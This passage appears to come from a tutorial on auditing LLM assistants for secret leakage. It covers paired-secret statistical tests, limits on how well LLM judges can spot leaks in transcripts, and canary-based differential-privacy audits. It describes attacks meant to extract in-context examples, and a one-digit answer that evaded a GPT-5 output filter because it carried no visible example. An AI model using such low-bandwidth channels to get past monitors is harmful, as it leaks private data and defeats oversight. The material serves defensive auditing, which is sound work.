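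These programs were deterministic, so a single pair of runs with different outputs proved a leak. For systems that behave randomly, as the archive assistant does, *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) compares the probability of an output under one secret with its probability under another. It uses a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every sample and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The tester chooses the rates of false alarms and missed leaks in advance. The tester must also specify which differences are too small to matter, since no number of samples can show that two probabilities are exactly equal.

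Wang and colleagues' method needs a specific output to compare, but many features of an assistant's replies might vary with the code. A decoder solves this by turning each set of replies into a guess that is either right or wrong, which a sequential test can handle. Suppose the officer tests only for accuracy above 50%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing an attacker who is right 55% of the time. With a fixed number of trials, she needs about 620. A sequential test stops after about 380 on average if the attacker's accuracy is 55%, and after about 270 if it is 50%. She must set the stopping rule before she starts, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at the first significant result raises too many false alarms.

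### What a judge can find in one transcript

Many companies would rather have a language model read the assistant's transcripts and flag any leaks. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, examined how well this can work when an assistant serves several customers and might give one of them another's data. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the possible transcripts when the system works correctly, and P₁ the probabilities when it leaks. A judge who sees one transcript, with each case equally likely, can be right at most this often:

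½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

The total variation distance (TV) is the best possible advantage in the distinguishing game. Here, the game is to distinguish a correct system from a leaking one, instead of one code from another.

When a customer asks a shop's assistant for the delivery address on her account, a correct system gives her own address and a leaking one gives someone else's. If both are ordinary addresses and the judge doesn't know which is hers, TV is zero and no judge, however capable, can do better than guess. But if the assistant gives her delivery address as "O+", a judge can see the error because that is a blood type.

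Xu tested nine language models as judges, using invented data. When TV was zero, they did no better than chance, as the theorem requires of any model. When every leaked value was of the wrong type, a 20-line program that checked the type was always right, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Adding a sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Some of the nine were older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and current ones may well notice more without the hint.

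Telling the judge models to imagine a second run with another customer's data didn't help. Their accuracy was 50.4%, and the value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the two runs, they were right 90% of the time.

The rule has to specify what to compare. When the judges compared only the field the customer had asked about, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of the pairs without a leak. Training a decoder on many pairs avoids choosing the rule by hand, because the decoder learns which differences correlate with the secret and which occur anyway.

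A judge who knows the secret can learn more from a single transcript than one who doesn't. If the officer picks the code at random and the assistant writes it when someone asks, coincidence is unlikely. But the judge still can't tell from one refusal whether a different code would have changed the wording.

Language models can also miss flaws in the test itself. Two of them checked an early version of Xu's test and concluded that no item could be decided from one transcript. But a simple count showed that, where the values had an order, the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of 28 pairs, so a judge could beat chance by always suspecting large values. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. The officer should use similar mechanical checks to confirm that nothing in her set-up, such as the order of the runs or the length of the system prompt, reveals the code.

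### Comparing a measured leak with a promised limit

Some systems have a mathematical limit on what they can leak, and a test can check whether the measured leak stays within it. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to methods that protect in-context examples, which are solved cases that an operator puts in the context to show a model how to do a task. A clinic might use real patient records as examples. The methods divide the examples into groups, run the model once per group, and add random noise when they combine the results. The noise provides differential privacy for each example.

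Their audit resembles a paired-secret test. For each run, a coin toss decides whether an easily recognised canary replaces one of the examples. An attacker who doesn't know how the coin landed sends a request designed to reveal the canary and guesses from the result whether it was there. Let T be the share of runs with the canary in which she says it was present, and F the share of runs without it in which she wrongly says so. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, differential privacy with budget ε promises that T is at most e^ε × F, and that 1 − F is at most e^ε × (1 − T). Rearranging gives the smallest ε that fits the attacker's results:

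measured ε = the larger of ln(T/F) and ln((1 − F)/(1 − T))

If an attacker raises false alarms in 10% of the runs without the canary, a promised ε of 1 allows them to detect the canary in at most 27% of the runs that contain it. Choi and colleagues tested three models on four datasets, and the table shows the range of their results.

| Promised ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 |
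| 4 | 1.41–1.72 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.16 |
| no noise | 2.18–2.81 |

All measured values are within the promised limits. A value reliably above the limit would have meant a mistake in the proof or the software. The large gap at ε = 8 could mean that the attack was weak or that the system leaks less than its guarantee allows. Choi and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the gap largely disappeared when they put all the examples in one group. Splitting the examples up apparently hides the canary partly, even without noise. *SnapAudit* (2025) also compares the measured privacy loss of such methods with the theoretical budget.

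The formula doesn't account for chance variation in the observed rates, and most of Choi and colleagues' tests used only 100 runs. Suppose an attacker detects the canary in 12 of 50 runs and raises a false alarm in 5 of 50. The measured ε is ln(0.24/0.10), or 0.88. But with 95% confidence limits, the detection rate could be as low as 13% and the false-alarm rate as high as 22%, so the results are consistent with no leak. An auditor can get a reliable lower bound by using these limits in the formula instead of the observed rates.

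Choi and colleagues also saw apparent leakage when ε was zero and the system didn't use the examples at all. They attribute this to random variation that would average out over many runs. For each value of ε, they chose the decision threshold that maximised the attacker's accuracy. If they chose it using the same runs they scored, the accuracy would tend to come out slightly above 50% even without a leak.

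### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack succeeds, with enough trials to rule out luck, the system leaks at least as much as the attacker learned. A failed attack shows only that this attacker learned little with this access and this number of trials.

Choi and colleagues ran the audit on Llama 3.1 8B with no noise, so only the grouping protected the canary, and the attacker was right 50.2% of the time. The same kind of attack worked well on larger models. They concluded that the small model wasn't good enough at following the attacker's instructions, so its score reflects a weak attack and doesn't show that the canary was safe.

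A defence can also stop one attack and fail against another. In a further test, GPT-5 checked every output and blocked any that revealed the examples. An attack that tried to make the model print the examples then did no better than chance. Choi and colleagues' attack needed only a one-digit answer that depended on whether the canary was present. It succeeded every time, because a single digit contains no example for GPT-5 to detect.

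The officer can test her attack by planting leaks of known size. Hriţcu and colleagues evaluated their methods on deliberately inserted bugs, and the best methods found more than 45 of them. She could make a copy of the assistant use "unfortunately" slightly more often when the code starts with a 7, then check whether her decoder detects the change. If it misses a planted leak that would matter, finding no leak in the real assistant is weak evidence that it has none. If it finds the planted leak, the test can detect leaks of that kind and size, though it may still miss others.

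More trials give a more precise estimate of one attacker's success rate, but only a proof can limit what a better attacker could do. Proofs exist for a model that never receives the code, for an assistant that can answer only yes or no, and for differentially private methods. An operator who has both a proof and a successful attack knows that the true leak lies between what the attack revealed and what the proof allows. If she has only a failed attack, she has an upper limit for that attacker alone.

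The answers from a test are therefore worth keeping. When someone publishes a better decoder, the officer can train and score it on the stored answers without running the assistant again. But the officer needs to collect new answers when the model version or system prompt changes.

### A template for the report

The right-hand column shows how the officer might fill in the template, with invented results.

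| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Archive assistant, with the exact model version, system prompt, settings and test dates |
| Secret | First digit of a four-digit code, drawn at random for each trial |
| User and privilege | Front-desk staff, who may know that a code exists but none of its digits |
| Permitted prompts | 50 requests for lists of order numbers, each in a new conversation |
| Observation | Full text of the replies, without timing or token probabilities |
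| Inference model | Decoder trained on replies for 5,000 other codes, with no knowledge of how the manager picks codes |
| Baselines | 10% by chance, and also 10% without access, because the codes are random |
| Attempts | 18 kinds of request and six decoders, with the best pair chosen on separate codes |
| Check on the attack | Found a planted leak that raised accuracy to 15%, and scored 10% when trained on shuffled codes |
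| Result | 131 correct guesses in 1,000 trials, or 13.1% (95% confidence interval 11.1% to 15.3%) |
| Proven upper limit | None, because the code is in the context |
| Conclusion | The assistant leaks information about the first digit to this attacker, and others may learn more |

If the decoder had been right 102 times, the interval would have been 8.5% to 12.2%. The conclusion would then be, "We found no leak to this attacker, whose true success rate is probably no higher than 12.2%. We did not test attackers who measure timing, send other kinds of request or know how the manager chooses codes."
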